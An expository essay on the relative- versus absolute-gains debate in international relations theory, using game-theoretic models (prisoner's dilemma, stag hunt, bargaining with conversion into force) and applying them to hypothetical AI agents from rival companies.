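# Relative and Absolute Gains Concerns in Artificial Agents

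## The dispute over relative and absolute gains

An agent's absolute gain from a deal is what it receives compared with having no deal. Its relative gain is what it receives minus what its rival receives. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about which measure guides states, because the answer bears on how often states cooperate when all of them could profit from it. The question also applies to artificial agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions over time in pursuit of goals. Such an agent's rival may be another AI system or a human group.

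Suppose a deal gives agent A 4 units of some resource and agent B 10, and that without the deal neither gets anything. A's absolute gain is 4, and its relative gain is 4 − 10, or −6. If A cares only about its own payoff, it accepts the deal. But A might refuse because it dislikes being behind, expects B to use the extra 6 units against it, doubts that B will hand over the 4, or is holding out for a split of 7 and 7. Someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell these motives apart, and they call for different remedies. For example, a guarantee of delivery would address A's doubts about B's honesty but not its dislike of being behind.

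### Anarchy

The argument about states starts from anarchy, the absence of an authority able to protect the parties and enforce their agreements. Two countries can trade peacefully for a century under anarchy, but they have no one to appeal to if the trading stops. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, describes a system of self-help in which no agency can make states keep their promises to one another, and infers that states will turn to violence more readily when they quarrel. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism, based an explanation of war on anarchy. The University of Birmingham's *Cooperation in the Contemporary World* summarizes his 1959 book as arguing that human nature and the domestic make-up of states account for particular wars, but that wars keep recurring because nothing at the global level prevents them.

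Anarchy alone does not determine whether A signs. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, objects that anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why states cooperate on some matters and fight over others. Each school therefore needs a further claim about how anarchy affects states. Under anarchy, no authority protects states or enforces their agreements. Neorealists worry mostly about the lack of protection, and neoliberal institutionalists about the lack of enforcement.

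### The neorealist position

In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer writes that Waltz's theory rests on two assumptions: states are the key actors and have no higher authority above them, and their primary motive is to survive. From these Waltz deduces that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because that improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing it. Waltz derives this wish to be ahead rather than assuming it. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he contrasts his view with that of Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of an earlier generation, who saw power as an end in itself. Neorealists see power as a possibly useful means, and think that a state runs risks with too much of it as well as with too little.

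Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this outlook to attack the idea that states will cooperate whenever all of them benefit. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists" and argues that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to keep others from improving their capabilities relative to its own. If a state believes that its partners are gaining more, it will turn down a deal, leave it or sharply limit its part in it, even if that means giving up large absolute gains, so it would refuse the deal of 4 and 10.

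As stated, the rule is too strong. Lieshout points out that Grieco compares one party with the other but not the deal with the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more and it resents the gap. A state that would do better without a deal will stay out of it, even if the deal would favour it over its partner. These cases show that a state cannot look only at the gap, though the gap may still matter. Any usable version of Grieco's claim therefore has to specify how much weight the gap and the absolute gain each receive. Grieco also offers a formula that does this, with a coefficient for the state's sensitivity to gaps.

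### The institutionalist position

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane, the best-known neoliberal institutionalist, starts from realist premises about what motivates states and tries to show that realist pessimism about cooperation does not follow from them. He argues that states mainly seek their own gain, so they have reason to cooperate wherever they share interests. The main obstacle is that a partner may cheat, and institutions (shared rules, monitoring, regular meetings) can make cheating easier to spot and less attractive.

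The model behind this argument is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented around 1950. The political scientist Robert Axelrod put it at the centre of the debate. Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, asks when cooperation will emerge among egoists without a central authority, and begins with two industrial nations that tax each other's exports. Both would be better off if both removed the barriers. Yet whatever one country does, the other does better by keeping its own. Each of the two players in the game must choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. In Axelrod's version the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff first:

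| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A scores higher by defecting either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Neither player considers the other's score in this reasoning, so two agents can fail to cooperate even if they don't care about the gap between their scores.

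Axelrod thinks that players who compare their scores with their partners' do worse as a result. "Don't be envious" is one of his four pieces of advice to players and national leaders. His evidence comes from computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one another. The winning program, which cooperated first and then copied its partner's last move, never outscored a partner. It won because it drew cooperation from many partners, while its rivals concentrated on outscoring theirs. The advice is good for a player whose only aim is a high total. It does not address the realist's concern that a partner who gets ahead may end the game, a danger that no table of payoffs represents.

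### What the two schools share

Both schools assume anarchy and treat states as rational egoists, which regard others only as means to their own ends. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) say that their theory, like realism, is "utilitarian and rationalistic". Grieco agrees that the newest liberals accept states as the major actors in world affairs and as unitary, rational agents. The agreement on rationality is less secure than the agreement on anarchy, because rationality is not one of the two assumptions that Mearsheimer attributes to Waltz. Still, neither school blames failed cooperation on stupidity or ill will. They disagree about what a self-interested state should want when nobody protects it.

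The disagreement has also narrowed since 1988. Keohane and Martin were replying to an article in which Mearsheimer wrote that states in a realist world must be motivated primarily by relative gains. They pointed out that he later conceded this may not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when states have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. They denied that they care only about cheating, and accepted that relative gains matter under some conditions, which depend among other things on the number of major powers and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. By the time of their exchange in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) were arguing about when relative gains matter and how much. Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal had each built models in which the effect of relative gains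 varies with circumstances. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to gaps in gains.

### Wanting to be ahead and needing to be ahead

A relative-gains concern is a disposition to give up some absolute gain to avoid falling behind a rival or to get further ahead. If A turns down the deal that gives it 4 and its rival 10 for one that gives each side 3, it gives up 1 unit to close a gap of 6. A could have either of two motives for this, and most of the implications for artificial agents depend on which.

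Imagine that A and B are AI research agents working for rival companies, and that they can swap the data each has cleaned. The swap would save A 4,000 hours of computing time and B 10,000. A's absolute gain would be the 4,000 hours, which it could spend on its own experiments. Its relative gain, which is its own gain minus B's, would be −6,000 hours.

A has a terminal concern if it cares about the gap for its own sake. For example, A might have learned to want to lead because engineers trained it in contests that rewarded it for its score minus its opponent's. It would then turn down the swap even if B worked on an unrelated problem and could never affect A.

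A has an instrumental concern if it cares about the gap only because the gap affects its own later absolute payoff. For example, if A wants only to finish its research, but B could spend its extra hours searching for weaknesses in the servers that A runs on, A may refuse the swap to protect the research. If B's advantage could not hurt A later, A would no longer object. A terminal concern would remain even then, which gives a way to tell the two apart, at least in principle.

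Waltz's states have an instrumental concern because they want a lead in order to survive. Morgenthau's statesmen, who pursue power as an end, come closer to having a terminal one. Grieco's position is harder to classify because it explains the concern by security, which is instrumental, but the formula puts the gap directly into what the state values, as if it were a taste. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, responds to this habit of explaining behaviour by preferences and instead traces the concern to the constraints that states face. The difference between instrumental and terminal concerns may seldom show in how states behave, because the danger from rivals is seldom wholly absent. It matters more for AI agents, because people who set up an interaction between two agents can sometimes remove the danger. That would remove an instrumental concern,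 but they would have to change the agent to remove a terminal one.

### Scarcity, haggling and cheating

Agents also quarrel for reasons unrelated to the gap between their gains, such as scarcity. Miller argues that the debate is poorly focused because all gains are relative in bargaining over a divisible good. When two states divide a dollar, each extra cent for one is a cent less for the other. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. Compared with everything India covets, accepting that line was a loss to India and a gain to China, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

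Miller is right about the dollar, but the example also shows that scarcity is different from a relative-gains concern. A party that wants as many cents as possible will fight just as hard for its share even if it doesn't care what its rival gets. Two AI agents bidding for the same block of processors compete because the processors are limited, and neither needs to care how the other does. Not every deal divides something fixed, either. The 14 units in the opening example exist only if both sides sign, and the same is true of the benefits of free trade in Axelrod's example. An agent shows a relative-gains concern when it accepts less for itself so that a rival will also have less, or at least will not pull ahead. Competition for a scarce good does not by itself give an agent a reason to do that.

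Haggling can look like a concern for relative gains. Keohane and Martin stress that there is usually more than one way to cooperate, and that the parties may disagree about which to choose because each divides the benefits differently. They may then fail to reach any deal, even if neither cheats or cares about the gap between their gains. If A turns down a deal that gives it 4 and the other party 10 because it hopes for 7 each, it is trying to raise its own payoff. An agent with this motive would accept the 4 if the offer were final and there were no later bargaining in which a reputation for toughness would help.

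Fear of being cheated concerns what A will receive. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B delivers, it can expect 2 of the promised 4 units on average, so it should refuse if it must give up 3 to sign. If a trusted third party holds both sides' contributions until each has delivered, A can sign safely. An agent with a relative-gains concern would still hesitate, because honest delivery puts B 6 units ahead. Grieco's central complaint against the institutionalists is that enforcement addresses the fear of cheating but also makes the gap certain in an unequal deal.

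### Why the question arises for artificial agents

Waltz could assume that states want to survive, and few readers would object. Lieshout adds that states learn by trial and error what survival requires, which is a reason to expect their conduct to fit their surroundings, but a state shielded from the results of its mistakes is likely to keep making them. Neither point can be safely applied to an AI agent, whose goals depend on what its developers specified and what training produced. One agent might want to complete a single task and be indifferent to what happens to it afterwards. Another might want as much of some resource as it can get, and a third might want to win. An agent might also have learned to track the gap between its own gains and others' in a setting where this helped it, and keep doing so in a setting where it loses a great deal as a result and gains no protection.

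Whether agents interact under anarchy also depends on who controls them. If the same company runs two agents, it has authority over both and can stop either one and make both deliver what they promised. If two agents work for hostile governments, no one has authority over both, however much control each government has over its own agent. The same is true of an AI system and a human group once nobody can restrain the system or hold the group to its word.

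Unselfish agents can face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the payoffs need not stand for self-interest, and that agents rationally pursuing any goals may all achieve less than if they had not each pursued those goals individually. If one AI agent is given the job of reducing malaria and another the job of restoring forests, neither is selfish in the ordinary sense, but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 can still describe their situation if the numbers count progress toward each agent's own goal. Each may also have reason to worry about what the other will do with a larger budget. For artificial agents, the "egoism" of the two schools need only mean having different goals.

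So whether A takes the 4 units depends on facts about A, B and the setting. The theory of states mostly fixes these facts by assumption, but for artificial agents they are open, so we have to ask more generally under what conditions a rival's gain counts against a deal.

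## How wanting to be ahead blocks agreements

Suppose that B can never use its gains against A, and that A knows this. A might still turn down the deal of 4 and 10 simply because it dislikes being behind. Whether it does depends on how strong the dislike is, and Grieco's formula puts a number on that:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the agent's own payoff and W is its rival's, so the gap, W − V, is positive when the rival is ahead and negative when the agent is. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is the weight the agent puts on the gap. U is the agent's utility, a score that ranks outcomes from worse to better. If k is zero, U equals V and the agent considers only its own payoff. In the notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco cites earlier work on payoffs and utility functions by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and the political theorist Michael Taylor.

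For A, the deal gives U = 4 − 6k. Without the deal, neither side gets anything, so the gap and U are both zero. A therefore refuses the deal when k exceeds 2/3. For example, the deal is worth 1 to A at k = 0.5 but −2 at k = 1. If B has the same kind of preference, its lead raises its utility from the deal to 10 + 6k.

Rearranging the formula gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, so A would give up as much as k/(1 + k) units of its own to reduce B's gain by one unit. At k = 2/3 this limit is 0.4. Rejecting the deal would mean giving up 4 units to deny B 10, which is the same ratio, so A is indifferent. At k = 1 the limit is half a unit. It rises with k but never reaches a full unit, so even an extremely sensitive agent would not destroy ten units of its own to take one from its rival. Spite, a terminal preference for frustrating another agent's preferences, has no such limit.

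Grieco's formula is milder than his verbal rule, under which a state turns down any deal that favours its partner. Lieshout gives the example of a deal that brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. At k = 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it signs even though its partner gains 35 units more. Lieshout counts this against the formula, because Grieco meant the coefficient k to make cooperation harder and held that it stays above zero even between allies. The formula and the rule do conflict, but the rule is the better one to give up because it ignores how much the state itself would gain.

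Lieshout's complaint that Grieco ignores the status quo also applies to the formula, but it is easily answered by measuring V and W as changes from what each side would have without the deal. The comparison then excludes any gap that already existed. If an alliance against a common enemy saves a state 100 units and saves its ally 150, the state joins unless k is above 2.

Lieshout's version gives the agent's payoff a weight λ and the difference between the two payoffs a weight 1 − λ. It ranks outcomes as Grieco's does if λ = 1/(1 + k), but it can also describe an agent that cares only about the gap (λ = 0), which Grieco's formula only approaches as k grows without limit. Lieshout expects states to give the gap more weight when they are close together and similar in power, because they then have more to fear from each other's growth. This concern is instrumental, since a terminal one would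 not fade just because the rival was weak or far away.

### From a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma

A terminal concern can also change the kind of game two agents are playing. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

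| k = 0 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to cooperate, A does best by cooperating too, which gets it 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to defect, A does best by defecting, which gets it 2 instead of 0. Two agents that trust each other can therefore catch the stag without enforcement, because neither gains by abandoning a partner who stays.

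Now give both agents a sensitivity coefficient. The two outcomes in which they do equally well keep their values, because there is no gap. Defecting on a cooperator becomes worth 3 + 3k, since the defector is 3 units ahead, and cooperating alone becomes worth −3k. Once k is above 1/3, defecting on a cooperator is worth more than the 4 from hunting together, and each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. At k = 1 the utilities are:

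| k = 1 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | −3, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, −3 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the outcomes ranked in the same order as in Axelrod's. The resources on offer have not changed, and both agents still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but each now prefers to defect even if it trusts the other to cooperate.

A smaller coefficient also makes cooperation harder. With k = 0, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. With these payoffs, the threshold rises to 2/3 + k, so an agent with k = 0.2 has to be about 87% sure that its partner will cooperate, and one with k = 1/3 has to be certain.

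Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concludes that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors and gives an important reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But Snidal also finds that it matters much less if the game in absolute gains is not already a prisoner's dilemma. Quite a modest k still ruins the stag hunt above, because hunting together yields only 1 unit more than defecting on a cooperator, while defecting opens a gap of 3, so the threshold is 1/3. If the stag were worth 10 to each hunter, the threshold would be 7/3. An agent's wish to be ahead is therefore most damaging where cooperation is only slightly better than taking advantage of a partner.

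The threat of a shared disaster also limits how far a concern for relative gains can block agreement. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Lieshout uses the game to argue that a player will accept the loser's payoff to avoid disaster. Suppose a driver who swerves alone gets 1 while the other gets 4, and a crash gives each of them −10. If the driver's sensitivity coefficient is k, swerving alone is worth 1 − 3k, while a crash is still worth −10 because it leaves the two level. If the other driver will not swerve, this driver still will unless k is above 11/3.

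The stag hunt also shows that Grieco's term "defensive positionalists" is ambiguous. The term suggests states that mind falling behind more than they enjoy leading, and Grieco describes them this way when introducing the formula. But the formula applies the same k in both directions, and the enjoyment of leading turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the value of defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 3 + 3k. An agent that disliked being behind but didn't value being ahead would still value that outcome at 3 and prefer the 4 from mutual cooperation, however large its k. It would need more confidence that its partner would cooperate (a probability of 5/6 at k = 1), but would have no reason to betray a partner it trusted. In an AI agent, the two dispositions could come from different training, and a reward equal to its own score minus its opponent's would encourage both.

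### Dividing the gains differently

If A objects only to the gap, B can offer to narrow it with a side payment, a transfer that makes the division of a deal's gains more even. Each unit B transfers raises A's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it is worth 1 + 2k to A. At k = 1, the original deal is worth −2 to A and each unit transferred is worth 3, so a transfer of 2/3 of a unit is enough to make the deal acceptable. In the data swap, B could lend A about 667 of its 10,000 hours and still come out far ahead.

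An equal split of 7 and 7 removes the gap altogether. A's utility is then 7 for any finite k, and so is B's. The concern does reduce the number of other divisions that both will accept, though. If both agents have the same k, the limits are as follows:

| k | Smallest share of the 14 that A accepts | Largest share B will let A have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 9.33 |
| 5 | 6.36 | 7.64 |
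| 10 | 6.67 | 7.33 |

The width of this range is 14/(1 + 2k), which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. Two agents with k = 10 can make the deal if they can divide the gains finely and measure them well. They could not make it if the gains came in indivisible blocks of 4 and 10 and neither agent had anything else to offer.

So a terminal concern with a finite k blocks a profitable deal only if something also stops the parties from redividing the gains. James Fearon, an American political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion about states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He argues that relative gains block a mutually profitable agreement only if the states cannot credibly promise not to use their gains to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. The first condition concerns instrumental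 motives, since an agent with a terminal concern minds the gap even if its partner's promises are reliable. The second applies to both kinds of concern, and Fearon complains that advocates of the relative-gains argument have not explained when it should hold.

Snidal had made the same complaint in 1991. Fearon reports that Grieco replied two years later that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible that they would routinely settle such worries by bargaining. This does not answer the complaint, because states that receive unequal gains from an agreement have agreed to it, so the inequality may only mean that their concern was weak. Grieco would need cases in which a state rejected a deal, or reduced its part in one, when a better division was possible in principle but could not be achieved.

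Fearon considers two things that could prevent such a division. One is a standoff over terms. At k = 1, A would accept any share above 4.67 and B would let A have up to 9.33, so each has a reason to hold out for the end of the range that favors it. But agents that didn't care about the gap would have an even wider range to fight over, so the standoff is a bargaining problem, and the relative-gains problem depends on it.

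The other is uncertainty, combined with a strong aversion to risk. Suppose A and B sign on equal terms, but chance will decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 10. Under Grieco's formula, the prospect of leading cancels out the prospect of trailing, and each expects a utility of 7. If they mind falling behind but get no utility from leading, each expects only 7 − 3k, so both refuse once k is above 7/3, even though each would still receive 7 units on average. They could agree to even out the gains afterwards, but the one that got 4 would have to trust the other to compensate it. According to Fearon, Snidal seems to allude to this possibility and notes that the literature on relative gains had not developed it systematically. It may apply to AI agents that trade research or software, because neither side can easily tell beforehand how much the other will gain.

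### Agents that care only about the gap

Side payments stop working if both agents care only about the gap. A's utility is then V − W and B's is W − V. Any division that puts one agent ahead puts the other behind, and an equal split is worth zero to both, the same as no deal. Agreement is still possible if only one agent is like this. If A cares only about the gap but B has k = 1, they could settle on 8 units for A and 6 for B. A's utility would be 8 − 6 = 2, and B's would be 6 − 2 = 4.

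If two agents each care only about being ahead of the other, no deal can make both better off, but then it is hard to say what they lose by refusing one. Fearon remarked in 1998 that if states have no mutual interest in cooperation, conflict is, normatively speaking, a good thing. In a zero-sum world, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so there are no joint gains to lose under anarchy. This is an objection to any realist who holds that states seek only relative gains and also describes anarchy as tragic.

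The formula confirms this. If both agents have the same finite k, B's satisfaction at leading cancels A's dissatisfaction at trailing, and their utilities add up to V + W. The deal still creates 14 units of utility in total, and if it fails, both agents are worse off than under a division they would have accepted. If they care only about the gap, their utilities always add up to zero, and they would be as content with an equal outcome that ruined them both as with one that made them both prosper.

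Terminal concern alone can therefore hardly produce a tragedy. If k is finite, a suitable division would secure the gains that the two sides could otherwise lose. If both sides care only about the gap, no division helps, but neither has lost anything by its own standards. A realist can avoid this problem by treating the concern as instrumental, so that states want security, which they can all lose at once. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, gives a model in which anarchy leaves states worse off because arming to deter an attack reduces the value of the status quo to a state.

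The objection has a further limit for artificial agents, because other people may bear the losses. When two AI agents that care only about outdoing each other refuse to swap data, the companies that deployed them lose 14,000 hours of computing time, even though the agents lose nothing by their own standards.

### More than two agents

Suppose A compares itself with the average of all the other agents instead of with a single rival, and agents outside the deal get nothing. The deal of 4 and 10 is then worth more to A as the number of agents grows, because A, though still 6 units behind B, pulls ahead of every agent left out. At k = 1, the deal is worth −2 to A if B is the only other agent. With a third agent, C, the others average 5, so the gap is only 1 and the deal is worth 3. With four agents, the others average 3.33, so A is ahead of the average and the deal is worth about 4.7. With eleven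 agents, it is worth 7.

With only two agents, A's refusal keeps B from gaining anything, but with three, B can turn to C. If C takes the same terms, A gets nothing while the others average 7, so A's utility is −7, compared with 3 if it had taken the deal. The risk of being left out restrains ordinary hard bargaining in much the same way. Fearon's 1998 article cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the way for Europe's single market. When talks with Britain stalled, the French and German leaders repeatedly raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area.

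These figures are only an illustration, and the averaging is not taken from Snidal's model. They are consistent with Snidal's central result that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases. Snidal concludes that relative gains cannot support the realist critique of cooperation in general, but may affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are most central. By that reasoning, a terminal concern with relative gains would harm cooperation more between two dominant AI systems than among fifty comparable ones.

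The illustration depends heavily on whom A compares itself with. If A minds trailing only B, the deal is worth −2 to A no matter how many others there are. An AI agent trained to beat one particular opponent might compare itself this way. Realists could make a similar point about states, since a great power may care much more about its main competitor than about a hundred small countries.

Having more agents can also make each one more willing to sign without making it more satisfied. Suppose B offers A and C each a deal that gives the signer 4 and B 10. If both sign, B gets 20 and A and C get 4 each. The other two agents then average 12, and A's utility is −4. If A refused while C signed, A's utility would be −7, so A signs, and C signs for the same reason. If neither had signed, both would have had a utility of zero. Here the concern for relative gains no longer blocks the agreements, but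 A and C are worse off by their own standards because they could not refuse together.

Snidal's result was one of the main subjects of the 1993 exchange. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments. According to Grieco and colleagues' summary of the exchange, Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of numbers does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. This is a stronger defence than claiming that the original assumptions were realistic, but it does not show how closely states resemble the actors in the model. In his reply, Powell returned to the choice between preferences and constraints as explanations. Powell and Snidal each presented their work as building on both realism and neoliberalism.

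### Evidence from trade negotiations

Both sides needed evidence that states had given up profitable deals because of a gap. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990, reissued in 2018), Grieco looked for it in the codes on non-tariff barriers that governments negotiated in the Tokyo Round, a series of world trade talks in the 1970s. Non-tariff barriers are obstacles to trade other than import taxes, such as product standards that foreign firms find hard to meet. The book compares how well realism and neoliberal institutionalism explain what governments did with the codes. It covers compliance, dispute settlement and attempts to write further rules between 1980 and 1987. Grieco again explains the failures by arguing that states are defensive positionalists.

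The political scientist Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japanese industry in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991). Japan was a military ally of the United States, so fear of war can't easily explain American worries about its growth. Mastanduno wrote that the immediate concern was economic well-being, not military security.

In Fearon's reading, the two studies show the United States, the European Community and Japan all bargaining hard for relative advantage. Fearon accepts that finding but doubts that it proves the relative-gains hypothesis, because both authors count any worry about a partner's faster growth as confirmation. A simpler explanation is possible in some high-technology industries, where costs fall as output rises, so the firm that sells more can undercut its competitors and sell even more. A government that expects its own firms to lose business this way has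 a reason to resist a lopsided deal to protect its country's future income, even if it doesn't care about the gap itself (k = 0).

Hard bargaining is also common in trade talks where the parties are haggling over who should concede. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon uses these cases to argue that the division of gains was a bigger obstacle than the risk of cheating. The cases also weaken the evidence for relative-gains concerns, since states that wanted only the best terms for themselves would have behaved the same way.

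A study could show a terminal concern only by finding a government that accepted less for its own country so that its partner would also have less, even though the partner's lead could not have harmed it later. Neither Grieco's trade disputes nor American policy towards Japan isolates such a choice, because a partner's commercial success could reduce a country's own income. Fearon would count worries about a partner's growth as evidence of an instrumental concern only if leaders feared that the partner would later use its advantage to coerce them. He finds little sign of that fear in either study, particularly Grieco's.

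## When a rival can turn its gains into force

An agent that doesn't care about the gap itself (k = 0) may still turn down a profitable deal if its partner could use the proceeds to attack it. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a summary for students, describes this problem for states. A government can spend its gains from trade on schools and health care or on weapons. Because power is relative, a state that can trade only on extremely unfavourable terms may prefer not to trade at all. The danger is conversion, which means using an advantage gained through cooperation to take something from the partner later.

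The prisoner's dilemma doesn't model a player turning its gains into force, even when the game is repeated, because every round offers the same choices and payoffs regardless of how the last one went. Miller points out in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once one player can eliminate the other.

In Powell's 1991 model, states care only about their absolute payoffs, but the constraints they face vary. When they would lose little by fighting, they refuse deals that would leave a partner well ahead. They accept such deals when fighting would be too damaging. Many of the differences between neorealism and institutionalism then become special cases of this model, with neorealist pessimism about cooperation fitting the first situation and institutionalist optimism the second.

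Miller explains the appeal of this approach by comparing it to economics. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and they attribute its different behaviour in the two cases to the market. If scholars of international relations instead attribute every refusal to cooperate to a preference for relative gains and every agreement to a preference for absolute gains, they are choosing between assumptions, and evidence can't settle the choice. Holding preferences fixed lets them ask what makes a state more or less concerned about gaps in gains.

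### A deal that would pay for an attack

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the cost of fighting can decide whether A signs. It is much simpler than a real conflict and does not reproduce the moves or payoffs of Powell's own game. A and B hold 10 units of resources each, and each wants only to end up with as many units as possible. Events unfold in three steps:

1. A and B decide whether to sign a deal that adds 4 units to A's holdings and 10 to B's. Both must agree.
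2. If they sign, the gains arrive.
3. Either agent may attack. A fight destroys a share c of everything the two hold, and the winner takes the rest. Each agent's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of its resources.

A has to reason backwards from the last step. After the deal A holds 14 units and B holds 20, so B's chance of winning is 20³/(20³ + 14³), or about 0.745. The winner takes 34(1 − c), so B expects about 25.3(1 − c) from attacking. B keeps 20 if it leaves A alone, so it gains by attacking when c is below about 0.21.

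| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **B's expected holdings if it attacks** | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| **B's holdings if it doesn't attack** | 20 | 20 |
| **A's expected holdings if it signs** | 7.8 | 14 |
| **A's holdings if it refuses** | 10 | 10 |

At c = 0.1, A foresees the attack and refuses the deal. At c = 0.3, B has no reason to attack, so A accepts the deal. Without the deal, neither agent attacks in either case, because each already has 10 units and an even fight over all 20 would leave it with an average of 9 at c = 0.1 or 7 at c = 0.3.

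A's sensitivity coefficient, k, was zero both when it refused and when it signed; only the cost of fighting changed. Explaining the same decisions with Grieco's formula would require a k above 2/3 for the refusal and below 2/3 for the signing. An observer who treated either estimate as a fixed trait of A would predict its next decision badly.

A may not know c, the loss from fighting. Suppose it thinks that c is either 0.1 or 0.3 and that B knows which. Signing brings A 7.8 units on average if c is 0.1 and 14 if it is 0.3, so A signs as long as it thinks the chance that c is 0.1 is below about 65%. A mistaken belief that B could attack with little loss can therefore block the deal just as a real threat would.

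B also loses when A refuses. It ends up with 10 units instead of the 20 it could have had in peace, so it would promise not to attack. A has no reason to believe the promise, because B would do better by breaking it once the gains arrived. This is a commitment problem, in which both agents prefer an arrangement that one of them would later have reason to abandon. Both already understand each other's motives, so better communication wouldn't help.

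### Concessions before and after signing

B can solve the problem by giving A a larger share at the start. If B transfers 2 units when they sign, A ends up with 16 and B with 18. B's chance of winning falls to about 0.587, and at c = 0.1 it expects about 17.97 units from an attack, slightly less than the 18 it already has. B then has no motive to attack, so A signs. A transfer of only 1 unit would fail, because B would then hold 19 and expect about 20.5 from fighting.

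This side payment works by changing the odds before B chooses whether to attack, unlike one that only eases an agent's dislike of being behind. A promise to hand over the 2 units later would not work, because B would have 20 units by then and would rather attack than drop to 18.

Suppose the original deal goes through at c = 0.1, and A then tries to prevent an attack by making concessions to B. B expects 22.8 units from an attack, so A hands over 2.8 to raise B's holdings to that level. But B now holds 22.8 units to A's 11.2, and its chance of winning has risen to 89%, so it can expect 27.3 from an attack. If A matches that too, the figure rises to 30.2. The concessions level off only when A has about 3.4 units left, roughly the amount a fight would destroy. A would have done better to fight at the outset, when it could expect 7.8.

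In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) analyses this problem for states that divide territory. In each period one state seizes or gives up some territory, and the other either accepts the new division or goes to war. War eliminates one of them, with odds that depend on how much territory each held in the previous period. A state that accepts a loss therefore enters the next period weaker. Fearon still proves that war does not occur if the states are not risk-seeking, can divide the territory as finely as they like, and face odds that change smoothly as territory changes hands. Each time, the demanding state takes only as much as the other would rather give up than fight over.

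### How much an advantage is worth in a fight

The illustration depends heavily on the cube. If the chance of winning were proportional to resources, B would win with probability 20/34. It would expect (20/34) × 34(1 − c) = 20(1 − c) from attacking, which is less than 20 whenever c is positive. A would expect 14(1 − c), which is less than 14, so neither would attack and A could safely sign.

Fearon gives a general formula that includes both cases. If a state holds a fraction x of all the resources, its chance of winning is xᵃ/(xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ). The exponent a measures how strongly the odds respond to resources. With a = 3, one percentage point more of the resources adds about three points to the chance of winning when the sides are nearly equal. The figures below apply the formula to holdings of 14 and 20:

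| Exponent a | B's chance of winning | B gains by attacking if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | never gains |
| 1 | 59% | never gains |
| 2 | 67% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 86% | 0.31 |

Even if B were certain to win, it would not gain by attacking if the fight destroyed more than about 41% of all resources, because less than the 20 units it already holds would be left. At an exponent of 0.5, the threat is A, which holds 41% of the resources but would win 46% of the time. A gains by attacking if c is below about 0.10. A poorer agent can therefore have more reason to fight than a richer one if it is hard to defeat.

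Fearon calls technology "offense dominant" when small changes in resources greatly shift the odds of winning a war, and "defense dominant" when they do not. If technology is offense dominant enough, the initially larger state gradually eliminates or nearly eliminates its neighbour. When it is defense dominant, concessions lead from almost any starting point to a stable and fairly even division, because each loss of territory makes the conceding state more willing to fight for what remains.

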